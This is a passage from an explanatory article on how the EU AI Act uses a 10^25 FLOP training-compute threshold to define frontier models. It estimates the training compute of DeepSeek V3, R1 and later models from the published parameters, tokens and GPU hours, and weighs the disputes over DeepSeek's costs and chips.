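# DeepSeek-V3 and R1 as a test of defining frontier AI by training compute

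## What does the law mean by a frontier model, and why does it count training compute?

A compute threshold is an amount of computation above which a law attaches duties, or a legal presumption, to an AI model. Legislators use these thresholds to identify frontier models, meaning the most capable models at a given time, on the theory that more computation produces more capable models. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, sets its threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations. American lawmakers have mostly used a threshold ten times higher, 10^26.

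Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company in Hangzhou, in 2023 with backing from the hedge fund High-Flyer. DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose language model, on 26 December 2024, and R1, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers, on 20 January 2025. It built R1 on top of V3 and let anyone download both. By the company's own figures, the training took about a third of 10^25 operations, yet the models scored close to the leading Western ones. In *DeepSeek*, an early 2025 analysis for the Washington think tank CSIS, Laura Caroli describes American policymakers "dramatically" reassessing Chinese AI after R1 came out. European regulators had a narrower problem, because both models appeared to fall below the threshold of 10^25 operations in EU law.

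### The technical terms

A language model is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train one, a developer feeds it text in short pieces called tokens and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to improve the model's predictions. All of this is arithmetic, and a floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one step of it, such as a single addition or multiplication of two real numbers. (The legal definition, in *Article 3* of the Act, also covers assigning a value to such a number.) Training compute is the total number of FLOP that a developer uses to train a model. The threshold is a total of this kind, which some people confuse with FLOP per second, the unit engineers use to rate the speed of chips. One Nvidia H100 chip working at half its peak speed would need about 640 years to perform 10^25 operations.

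Pre-training is the long first stage of training, which gives a model its general abilities using a large body of data. Fine-tuning is further training on selected data, which adapts the model to a purpose such as following instructions or doing mathematics. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, point out that both stages use the same underlying operations and differ only in the amount of training, the kind of data and the effects. In the three families of models they plotted, fine-tuning took less than a tenth as much compute as pre-training.

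In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a scoring rule or another model grades them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. DeepSeek used this method, along with some other training stages, to turn V3 into R1. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that each token passes through only part of the model's parameters. It has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion of them on any one token, and only those 37 billion require arithmetic. A mixture-of-experts model can therefore be very large and still have a modest FLOP count.

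### Article 51

The AI Act's rules apply to "general-purpose AI models", which can competently perform a wide range of tasks and be built into other companies' products. Under a rule of thumb in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model qualifies if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. V3 and R1 easily meet this test. Frontier models are a smaller class within this one, which the Act calls "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk".

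*Article 51*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, places a model in the smaller class if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that the model has "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3 defines as capabilities that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced" general-purpose models. The second is that the Commission, the EU's executive, designates the model as having equivalent capabilities or impact. Training compute serves as evidence of capability, which is the legal test. Under the article's second paragraph, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

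"Most advanced" is a relative standard, and the European Commission reads it as one, so the level of capability that counts should change as models improve. The compute threshold, however, stays at 10^25 until the Commission amends it. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the thresholds, and to add benchmarks and other indicators, when this is necessary to keep up with the state of the art. It would do so by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. The article lists algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change, so the legislators knew that the relation between compute and capability would shift. They did not specify how quickly the threshold should change, and Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that the Act contains no automatic formula for adjusting it.

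Under Article 51, a model that matches the best in the world has high-impact capabilities and belongs in the class, even if it was trained on less than 10^25 FLOP. But someone has to establish that it has those capabilities, and the Act leaves it to the European Commission to specify the tools and benchmarks for doing so. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission took the position that, until it adopts a delegated act on the matter, a company must notify it only if the company crosses the compute threshold or heavily modifies a model that already has high-impact capabilities. A developer that trains a new model below the threshold therefore has nothing to report, and if the model belongs in the class, the Commission has to find that out and designate it.

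Annex XIII of the Act, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, lists what the Commission must take into account when it designates a model:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute, or stand-ins for it such as cost, time or energy
- the kinds of input and output the model handles, including special ones such as biological sequences
- benchmark results and other evaluations, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
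- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access
- the number of registered end-users

The annex does not weight its criteria or set a minimum score, so the Commission has wide discretion. It can designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the Act's scientific panel. Under Article 52, a company whose model has been designated can ask the Commission to reassess it after six months, but only for reasons that have arisen since the decision.

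### Notification and rebuttal

Article 52 also requires the provider, which is the company that develops the model and puts it on the EU market under its own name, to notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model meets the condition or the provider learns that it will. The second case matters more in practice because companies allocate chips to a big training run well in advance. The Commission therefore expects them to estimate the total compute before pre-training begins, and to notify it then if the estimate is over 10^25. A company with a lower estimate must keep monitoring its compute use for as long as the model exists.

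The provider can attach arguments that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The natural argument is that the model is not among the most advanced, supported by benchmark results or forecasts. The provider must prove its case, and the Commission will also consider how far the compute exceeds the threshold. Safety measures do not help, because the Commission regards them as a way to manage the risk, not as grounds for leaving the class. The provider's duties continue while the Commission considers the arguments. If it accepts them, the duties end on the day it informs the provider.

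The 10^25 threshold mostly determines whether the company or the Commission has to act first. A company whose model exceeds it must notify the Commission and can then try to contest the classification. For a model below the threshold, the Commission has to notice the model, collect the evidence and justify a decision to classify it.

### Duties above and below the line

Every provider of a general-purpose model has documentation and copyright duties under *Article 53*. Providers of models with systemic risk also have safety duties under *Article 55*, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu. A free and open-source release removes some of the documentation duties, but only for models without systemic risk.

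| Duty | Below the line | Below the line, open-source | Above the line, open-source or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Documentation for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| An authorised representative in the EU, for foreign providers | Yes | No | Yes |
| A copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A public summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
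| Notification of the Commission | No | No | Yes |
| Model evaluation, including adversarial testing | No | No | Yes |
| Assessment and mitigation of systemic risks | No | No | Yes |
| Tracking and reporting of serious incidents | No | No | Yes |
| Cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure | No | No | Yes |

A model that the Commission designates carries the same duties as one above the compute threshold. These duties add a lot for an open-source developer, which otherwise must have only a copyright policy and a summary of its training data. Once its model is designated or passes the threshold, the developer must meet every requirement in the table.

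DeepSeek may not qualify for the exemption, even though its models are free to download. The licence must let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model, and the developer must publish the weights (the trained parameters) and information on architecture and usage. CSIS judged that R1 seemed to meet these conditions, but saw a possible obstacle in a recital, an explanatory passage of the Act. Under the recital, a developer loses the exemption if it makes money from its model or takes personal data in return for it, and DeepSeek's privacy policy allowed wide uses of personal data. The European Commission later framed the question as whether people must hand over personal data to access the model. That seems to help DeepSeek, since people can download the weights and run them without using the company's app, though the Commission does not discuss this case in its guidelines.

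The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But according to the Commission's *General FAQ*, providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the duties began. This makes compliance somewhat less urgent for the original V3 and R1.

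### Why legislators chose compute

Training compute is known early because the developer plans it. Testing for capability would be more direct, but *Recital 111* gives one reason the legislators hesitated to rely on it. People may understand the full range of a model's capabilities only after it is on the market and in use, and a rule that waited for that knowledge would come late. Timing matters most for open models. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers that predates the guidelines, notes that safety measures are harder to apply after an open release, so a provider may need to assess the risks beforehand.

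Compute is also cheap to work out. For a standard model, in which every token passes through all the parameters, the usual approximation is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

A developer can estimate training compute from the number of parameters and training tokens. The European Commission gives the example of a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which comes to about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. A developer can also multiply the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. Both methods use only figures that a developer already has, and the Commission accepts an error of up to 30%. Measuring compute also means that regulators don't have to set separate limits for model size and the amount of data.

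Training compute is easy for the developer to calculate, but an outsider cannot determine it from the finished model. Ansari observes that the European and American thresholds have both relied on figures that companies report themselves, with no independent technical way to check them. Yet the common view, which Ansari also reports, is that compute suits regulators because it is detectable, excludable (governments can restrict access to chips) and quantifiable.

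The third reason is that compute had tracked capability well. Pistillo and Villalobos call scaling laws the "bedrock" of compute thresholds. Researchers had found in experiments that performance improves by a predictable amount as developers increase compute, data and parameters. The threshold also seemed to be set at a sensible level. Around 20 models appeared to exceed 10^25 FLOP at the end of December 2024, and none was known to exceed 10^26. The Commission said that a handful of companies were developing models of this class. It put the cost of training at the EU threshold in the tens of millions of euros, so a small firm or a university was unlikely to reach it by accident.

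Recital 111 calls training compute "one of the relevant approximations" for capability, and describes the threshold as an initial one. A scaling law holds for a given way of training, and if developers find a better way, they can reach the same performance with less compute. The system only had to assume that models below the threshold would not be at the frontier, or that exceptions would be rare enough for the Commission to designate individually. Catching a mediocre model that used a lot of compute does little harm, because its developer has every reason to point out the error. Missing an excellent model that used little is harder to correct, since its developer has no such reason to come forward.

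The Act's negotiators had assumed that the top tier would hold only a handful of providers. DeepSeek called that assumption into question within six months of the Act's entry into force. CSIS estimated that R1's training compute was "well below" 10^25 FLOP but thought the Commission might designate it anyway. It also noted that European start-ups might copy R1's methods, and that designating R1 could then lead to a large number of models with systemic risk.

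## How much compute did V3 and R1 take, by DeepSeek's own figures?

By the standard formula, DeepSeek used about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train V3, a third of the EU threshold. Including the arithmetic that the formula omits, the total is close to 4 × 10^24. Training R1 added little. DeepSeek published most of what an outsider needs to check these numbers, though some people doubt the published figures.

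### Counting from parameters and tokens

In its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek gives V3 37 billion active parameters, meaning the parameters that work on any one token, and 14.8 trillion tokens of pre-training text. The usual approximation then gives

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

The 6 is the sum of 2 operations per active parameter in the forward pass and 4 in the backward pass. In the forward pass, the model predicts the next token. It multiplies each active parameter by one number and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations. In the backward pass, the training software calculates how the prediction error depends on each parameter, to determine which way to adjust it. It also calculates how the error depends on each layer's inputs, so that it can continue the calculation in the layer before. Each of these two calculations takes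 one multiplication and one addition per parameter.

V3 has 61 layers, and 58 of them each contain 256 separate blocks of parameters, called "experts", plus one shared expert that processes every token. Each of those 58 layers uses only 8 of the 256 experts for a given token, which is why the formula uses active parameters.

Anyone can check the 37 billion figure, because DeepSeek released the model. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the compute behind AI models, calculated from V3's configuration file that the selectable experts hold about 653 billion of the 671 billion parameters. V3 uses one in 32 of these experts for each token, or about 20 billion parameters. It also uses nearly all of the remaining 18 billion for every token, so the total is close to DeepSeek's figure. Nobody can read the number of training tokens off the finished model.

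Using all 671 billion of V3's parameters in the formula would give 6 × 10^25 FLOP, six times the EU threshold.

### What the formula leaves out

The largest omission is attention, the step in which the model compares each token with the tokens before it. The compute attention requires depends on the length of the text as well as the size of the model, so a count of parameters misses part of it. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek engineers, puts the full training compute at about 250 billion operations per token for texts of 4,096 tokens, compared with 222 billion from the formula. Using the paper's figure raises the estimate of pre-training compute to 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

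DeepSeek also trained V3 to predict one token further ahead than usual, which required an extra layer and a second pass through the part of the model that chooses the output token. The published dimensions suggest that this added about 1.6 billion active parameters during training. Although DeepSeek could discard the extra module afterwards, the computation used in training adds roughly 4%, or 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, to the formula's result.

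After pre-training, DeepSeek trained V3 to handle longer texts, first of 32,000 tokens and then of 128,000. Each phase ran for 1,000 steps and covered about 63 billion tokens. Together they used less than 1% as much text as pre-training but 4.5% as many GPU hours (a GPU hour is one graphics processor in use for one hour). Much of the difference comes from attention, which, with V3's dimensions, takes about 30 billion operations per token at the original length, 250 billion at 32,000 tokens and nearly 1,000 billion at 128,000. The two phases together took roughly 10^23 FLOP.

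With these additions, V3 took about 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP, about a fifth more than the simple formula gives. The difference is within the 30% error that the European Commission accepts, and it leaves V3 on the same side of the threshold. A difference of this size can matter for a model just under the threshold.

*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) reached a similar result with its own cost formulas, which predict 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP and about 2.5 million GPU hours for V3. DeepSeek reported 2.8 million hours, which is about what one would expect for a model of this design and a data set of this size. The similarity doesn't prove that DeepSeek reported its inputs honestly.

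### Counting from chips and hours

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia modified to comply with American export controls. It has slower connections between chips, but it does the arithmetic used in AI training just as fast. DeepSeek broke down the hours as follows, assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU hour:

| Stage of V3's training | H800 GPU hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
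|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training (fine-tuning and reinforcement learning) | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The widely quoted $5.6 million is thus the number of GPU hours multiplied by an assumed hourly price. It covers only the official training of V3, and DeepSeek stated that it excludes earlier research and experiments.

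To turn hours into FLOP, one multiplies:

training compute = GPU hours × 3,600 seconds × peak speed × utilisation.

Utilisation is the share of the peak that the chips achieve on the model's own arithmetic, and the peak depends on the precision of the numbers. Zhao and colleagues' measurements imply a peak of about 989 trillion operations per second for 16-bit numbers, the usual format for training. With 8-bit numbers, which are less precise, the chip can in theory work twice as fast. Pre-training lasted 2.664 million GPU hours, or 9.6 billion chip-seconds. If every chip had run at its peak throughout, the totals would have been:

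- 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP with 16-bit numbers
- 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP with 8-bit numbers

The formula's 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP is therefore about 35% of the 16-bit peak, or 17% of the 8-bit peak. The true peak for V3 is somewhere between the two, because DeepSeek did most of the big multiplications with 8-bit numbers but kept attention and some other sensitive parts at higher precision. Engineers often quote the percentage of the 16-bit peak anyway, as DeepSeek does.

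Using 8-bit numbers saved time and money without reducing the FLOP count. A multiplication of two 8-bit numbers is one operation, just like a multiplication of two 16-bit numbers, and the AI Act's definition doesn't give less weight to lower precision. (DeepSeek itself does so in some of its later charts, where an 8-bit operation counts as half.)

Epoch AI calculated a utilisation of about 23%, which seems to contradict both percentages. It assumed that DeepSeek had the slower PCIe version of the H800, with an 8-bit peak of 1,500 trillion operations per second. Zhao and colleagues later wrote that DeepSeek uses the SXM version, which has a peak of nearly 2,000 trillion. Using the higher peak lowers Epoch AI's figure to 17% without changing the total of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

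DeepSeek's own measurements fit these figures. Zhao and colleagues reported that the 2,048 chips processed 272.8 billion tokens a day. At that rate, 14.8 trillion tokens take 54 days, which matches the table's 2.664 million chip-hours. Each chip ran at a measured 385 trillion operations per second, or 38.9% of the 16-bit peak. This is higher than the 35% above because it includes attention. Zhao and colleagues also gave a figure of 432 trillion, or 43.7%, which adds comparisons between each token and later tokens, although the model doesn't use them. Developers can therefore report totals that differ by 12% for the same training run, depending on which operations they count.

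Multiplying 385 trillion by 9.6 billion chip-seconds gives 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, the same as the count from tokens. The two figures agree partly because engineers calculate the speed of a training run from the number of tokens it processes. If DeepSeek reported the chip-hours correctly, V3's pre-training could not have exceeded 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP, even with perfect efficiency.

Real training runs fall far short of perfect efficiency. Chips have to exchange data, and in V3 the experts for a single token can sit on several different machines. DeepSeek set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip for communication. The chips also spent about a tenth of each training step waiting for one another.

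### What it would have taken to reach 10^25

To reach the EU threshold in the reported hours, DeepSeek would have needed to run its chips at 105% of their 16-bit peak speed, which is impossible, or at 53% of their 8-bit peak. The 8-bit rate is possible in theory, but it is three times the speed DeepSeek reported, and DeepSeek did part of the work in the slower 16-bit format.

Alternatively, DeepSeek could have trained for longer. At V3's actual pace, 10^25 FLOP would have taken about 8.1 million GPU hours by the simple formula, or about 7.2 million counting attention. On 2,048 chips, that is about five months instead of less than two. At $2 an hour, the training would have cost $14 million to $16 million, near the bottom of the "tens of millions of euros" that the European Commission expects a model at the threshold to cost. DeepSeek would also have needed about 40 trillion tokens of text,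 or a larger model.

V3 would have crossed the threshold only if DeepSeek had understated its pre-training compute by a factor of about two and a half.

### What R1 added

DeepSeek did not disclose R1's training hours until September 2025, eight months after the release. The figures are in a later version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), again at an assumed $2 an hour:

| Stage of R1's training | H800 GPU hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
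|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating the fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

R1-Zero was a first version that DeepSeek trained from the pre-trained V3 using only reinforcement learning. It reasoned well, but its answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek went back to the pre-trained V3 and alternated fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. Training took about 198 hours on 512 chips for R1-Zero and about 80 hours on the same chips for R1. These hours are in addition to V3's, so the $294,000 covers turning V3 into a reasoning model but not training V3 itself.

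DeepSeek gave no FLOP total for this stage, but the reported hours set an upper bound. If the chips had run at their 8-bit peak for all 147,000 GPU-hours, R1 would have added 1.05 × 10^24 FLOP. At the speed of V3's pre-training, it would have added about 2 × 10^23. The true figure may well be lower still, because chips in reinforcement learning spend much of their time generating answers token by token, which tends to use less of their arithmetic capacity.

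The fine-tuning took very little compute. DeepSeek used about 805,000 examples averaging some 5,400 tokens each. Three passes over them would take about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, a thousandth of the compute used for V3's pre-training.

Before DeepSeek published R1's GPU hours, Epoch AI estimated from the available details that the reinforcement learning stage that produced R1-Zero took 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP, and that everything between V3 and R1 cost about $1 million. It assumed about 8,000 training steps, each with 1,024 questions and 64 answers per question. Epoch AI took the question and answer counts from DeepSeek's earlier work and called them the biggest source of uncertainty. DeepSeek later reported 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question. This comes to about 5 million answers, compared with more than 500 million under Epoch AI's assumptions.

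With the real settings and the same average answer length, Epoch AI's method gives only about 6 × 10^21 FLOP. Longer answers would raise this, perhaps by a lot, but the original estimate was certainly too high for 16-bit arithmetic, since it would have required the chips to run at 170% of their peak. Outsiders can estimate pre-training compute fairly well from two published numbers, but reinforcement learning is much harder to estimate because its compute depends on settings that developers often don't publish.

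Adding V3's post-training and R1's training to V3's 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP gives a total of at most about 5 × 10^24, or half the EU threshold. That total assumes the chips ran at their full 8-bit peak for every hour of the added training. A more realistic total is 4.1 × 10^24.

### Comparison with other models

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the EU threshold | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
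| V3, simple formula | 3.3 × 10^24 | 0.33 | DeepSeek's parameters and tokens |
| V3, with the omitted arithmetic | 3.9 × 10^24 | 0.39 | DeepSeek's figures and V3's dimensions |
| V3 and R1, realistic | 4.1 × 10^24 | 0.41 | R1's hours at V3's speed |
| V3 and R1, upper limit | 5.0 × 10^24 | 0.50 | Post-training and R1's hours at the 8-bit peak |
| Llama 3 70B | about 6 × 10^24 | 0.6 | Epoch AI's comparison with V3 |
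| GPT-4 | about 2 × 10^25 (estimate) | 2 | Outside estimate |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3.8 | Meta's figure |
| GPT-4o | about 4 × 10^25 (estimate) | 4 | Outside estimate, very uncertain |

Llama 3.1 405B is the best comparison, because Meta published its size and how much data it was trained on. The model uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, and Zhao and colleagues put its training compute at 2,448 billion operations per token, against 250 billion for V3. Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens, slightly more than DeepSeek used for V3. Llama therefore took about ten times as much compute as V3, and nearly all of the difference comes from the number of parameters used for each token.

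OpenAI has not published the training compute of GPT-4 or GPT-4o. The estimate for GPT-4 relies on unconfirmed reports about its size and data, and the estimate for GPT-4o is based on even less evidence. Both models probably took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, but the exact ratio of either figure to V3's is too uncertain to base an argument on.

Epoch AI has also compiled a list of 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimates were trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, the EU threshold. It could use benchmark scores to find candidates among language models, because a strong model might have used a lot of compute. V3 is an exception, as its scores would have suggested a much larger training run than it had.

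### DeepSeek's later models

V3.1 and V3.2, DeepSeek's updates to V3 during 2025, almost certainly stayed below the threshold. They kept V3's design, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) lists the base model of V3.2 with the same 37 billion active parameters. Because DeepSeek built these models by training V3 further, V3's compute counts toward their totals, which leaves about 6 × 10^24 FLOP before they reach the threshold. An update is very unlikely to have used that much. It would take about 24 trillion more tokens of ordinary training, well over the whole of V3's original data. With texts of 128,000 tokens and V3's original form of attention, it would take only about 5 trillion, but that is still 40 times as much text as V3 saw in its own long-text training.

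DeepSeek trained the V4 models from scratch and released them in April 2026. V4.1-Flash followed in September. The simple formula gives:

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Compute by the formula (FLOP) | Share of the EU threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 33% |
| V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 25% |
| V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | 97% |
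| V4.1-Flash | 16 billion | 45 trillion | 4.3 × 10^24 | 43% |

The formula puts V4-Pro just under the EU threshold of 10^25, but it omits some computation, which probably adds more than the 3% needed to cross it. V4-Pro has the same kind of extra prediction module as V3, where it added about 4%, and a similar share would be enough by itself. Attention adds something too, although V4's design reduces the compute it needs, and DeepSeek extended the training texts step by step to a million tokens. After pre-training, DeepSeek also trained separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics, coding and instruction following, then used them to teach a single final model. V4-Pro therefore probably crossed the threshold narrowly, and if so it was the first DeepSeek model to do so.

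A developer using the European Commission's 30% margin of error could honestly arrive at a figure on either side of the threshold. DeepSeek's (2026) model card for V4 gives the total and active parameters but not the number of training tokens or the training compute, so it doesn't settle the matter.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that the model uses 8 billion parameters per token when it reads a prompt and 16 billion when it writes. In training, a model makes a prediction at each position in the text, so 16 billion is the safer figure for estimating training compute. The resulting estimate is still less than half of both the threshold and V4-Pro's compute.

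Yet DeepSeek (2026) wrote in its September announcement that V4.1-Flash had outperformed V4-Pro in tests by several parties. From 14 September, it redirected requests for V4-Pro to the smaller model until a V4.1-Pro was ready. DeepSeek attributed part of the improvement to larger-scale reinforcement learning, which the formula doesn't count. V4.1-Flash would exceed the EU threshold only if that extra training had used more compute than all of its pre-training.

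## Can the reported figures be believed?

DeepSeek's figures for V3's final training run are believable, although outsiders cannot directly verify two of them, the number of training tokens and the GPU hours. The figures are consistent with each other, with the model DeepSeek released, and with the speeds other engineers get from the same generation of chips.

Most doubts in early 2025 were about how much money DeepSeek had spent or how many chips it had. Press coverage often mixed these up with the training figures. The technology news site TechSpot contrasted a training cost of $5.576 million for R1 (actually V3's) with "true costs" of $1.6 billion, an outside estimate of DeepSeek's spending on servers. A compute threshold depends only on the operations used to train a model, so DeepSeek could have spent billions on chips and still have trained V3 with a third of the compute set as the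 EU limit.

### The money

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told Bloomberg Television in February 2025 that DeepSeek's figure of under $6 million was "exaggerated and a little bit misleading". He said DeepSeek seemed to have reported only the cost of the final round of training, a fraction of the total (Fortune, 2025). DeepSeek had already said this in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, so the objection applies more to the headlines than to the company's claim.

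The best-known estimate of the total comes from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis. In *DeepSeek Debates*, published on 31 January 2025, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) put DeepSeek's spending on servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating them at $944 million. They were "confident" only that the company had spent more than $500 million on hardware over its history, and they referred readers to the firm's own model of chip supply for details. They accepted the $6 million figure as the GPU cost of the pre-training run but called it "wrong" as a cost for V3, comparing it to quoting one line of a product's bill of materials as the price of the whole product.

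Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, an American competitor of DeepSeek, accepted the $6 million figure in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. But he objected to comparing the cost of one Chinese training run with the billions that American companies spend in total. He compared it instead with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. On that comparison, V3 was several times cheaper, but not hundreds of times. Amodei thought DeepSeek's total spending as a company was "not vastly different" from that of the American labs.

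*DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, an article in the newsletter Interconnects, estimated that DeepSeek cost about $500 million a year to run. Its author, who builds open language models at the research institute Ai2, called it deceptive to price a model at the market rate for its final training run. In a later note in the article, he concedes that DeepSeek had openly stated what its figure excluded.

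Even for the final run, the dollar figure depends on an assumed price of $2 per GPU hour, though the FLOP count does not. The Next Platform's *How Did DeepSeek Train Its AI Model On A Lot Less* says nobody outside knew whether this was the going rate in China. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* assumes $10,000 per chip per year, or about $1.14 an hour, and gets $2.9 million for roughly the same number of hours.

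### The chips

In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, told CNBC that DeepSeek had "about fifty thousand H100s". He said DeepSeek couldn't talk about them because American export controls banned their sale to China (Zafar, *Chinese AI Lab DeepSeek Has 50,000 NVIDIA H100 AI GPUs*). Elon Musk seemed to agree, according to The Express Tribune.

Wang gave no source for the number. Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, guessed that it came from a November 2024 post in which Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said DeepSeek had more than 50,000 "Hopper" chips. Hopper is a generation of Nvidia chips that includes the H100, the H800 that DeepSeek says it used for V3, and the H20, a version for the Chinese market that is much less useful for training.

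Patel and colleagues made this correction themselves in their January article. They believed that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Hopper chips, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, and that it had ordered many more H20s. DeepSeek shared the chips with High-Flyer, which used some for trading. Amodei had also said in interviews that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s, but he withdrew the statement in a footnote. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reported at least 20,000 Hoppers, half of them H100s, but it also cited Patel, so the apparent agreement that DeepSeek had a large number of chips depends heavily on one analyst.

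Whether DeepSeek had any H100s is still disputed. According to a September 2025 Reuters report carried by CTV News, American officials alleged in June that DeepSeek had obtained "large volumes" of them after the export controls took effect. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. Having a large number of Nvidia chips would not by itself prove smuggling, because exports of the H800 to China were legal for about a year. Gregory Allen told Congress that Nvidia's disclosed sales to China exceeded $9 billion in roughly that period.

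The evidence about the machine DeepSeek used for V3 is better. Zhao and colleagues wrote that their network design could in theory connect 16,384 chips, but that they deployed just over 2,000 because of "policy and regulatory constraints". Stratechery also pointed out that DeepSeek's programmers wrote low-level code to reserve part of every chip for communication, which would hardly be worth the effort unless the connections between chips were slow, as they are on the H800. This suggests that DeepSeek did train V3 on H800s, but it isn't evidence about any other chips the company may have kept elsewhere.

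Which of the two chips DeepSeek used makes little difference to the FLOP count, because both do arithmetic at the same speed. A larger fleet would only have made a larger run easier. At V3's measured speed, 20,000 H100s and H800s could have performed 10^25 operations in about 15 days if DeepSeek had been able to use them all at once. It probably couldn't, because Patel and colleagues wrote that the chips were in different places and were also used for other work. But even the 2,048 chips that DeepSeek acknowledged would have been enough, given more time. DeepSeek therefore had the means to train a model above the threshold, but that isn't evidence that V3 was above it.

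### R1's missing hours

Patel and colleagues made one accusation about training compute itself. The first version of *DeepSeek-R1*, in January 2025, gave no compute figure, and they wrote that this was "not an accident". They argued that reinforcement learning and generating synthetic data (training text written by a model) had required a lot of computation, and that publishing the amount would have shown that DeepSeek had more chips than it had publicly suggested.

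The figures that DeepSeek published in September 2025 don't fit this explanation. It reported 147,000 GPU hours for R1, including only 5,000 for creating the fine-tuning data. The two main training stages ran on 512 chips, a quarter of the number DeepSeek had already acknowledged using for V3. V3's full cluster could have supplied all 147,000 hours in three days. If these figures are right, publishing them in January would have revealed nothing about a hidden fleet of chips.

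The numbers also come from DeepSeek, and a reader who suspected the company of hiding R1's compute in January has no special reason to trust its account eight months later. But that reader can still compare the hours with the work DeepSeek described. R1-Zero's training involved about 5.3 million answers and took 101,000 GPU hours, or 68 seconds of one chip's time per answer. Epoch AI put the average answer at around 4,000 tokens, so each chip had to produce only about 60 tokens a second.

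Chips of this kind can work much faster. Epoch AI reported that DeepSeek's public service delivered about 50 tokens a second per request. In an idealised version of the serving system that Zhao and colleagues describe, each chip works on about 32 tokens at once. Together these figures imply well over 1,000 tokens a second per chip. Training also involved grading the answers and updating the model, and the answers grew longer as it went on, which would use some of the spare capacity. Even so, the reported hours look like more than enough for the work.

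Outsiders expected R1 to be cheap before DeepSeek reported R1's training hours. Amodei thought that producing it from V3 was "probably very cheap", and Epoch AI estimated a cost of $1 million, more than three times what DeepSeek later reported.

The disclosure doesn't establish the size of the fleet or cover failed attempts. In it, DeepSeek wrote that it had prepared its experiments on a smaller model with A100s, an older Nvidia chip. Reuters described this as the company's first acknowledgement that it owned any A100s. DeepSeek didn't report the hours used for this work.

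### Could DeepSeek have trained V3 in the reported hours?

Some people doubted that 2.8 million GPU hours were enough to train V3. Ben Thompson of Stratechery compared the arithmetic V3 needed with the peak speed of 2,048 H800s and concluded that "the burden of proof is on the doubters". With his inputs, training would have taken about 700,000 GPU hours at peak speed, a quarter of what DeepSeek reported. But no one trains at peak speed, so a better test is whether other engineers achieve about a quarter of it.

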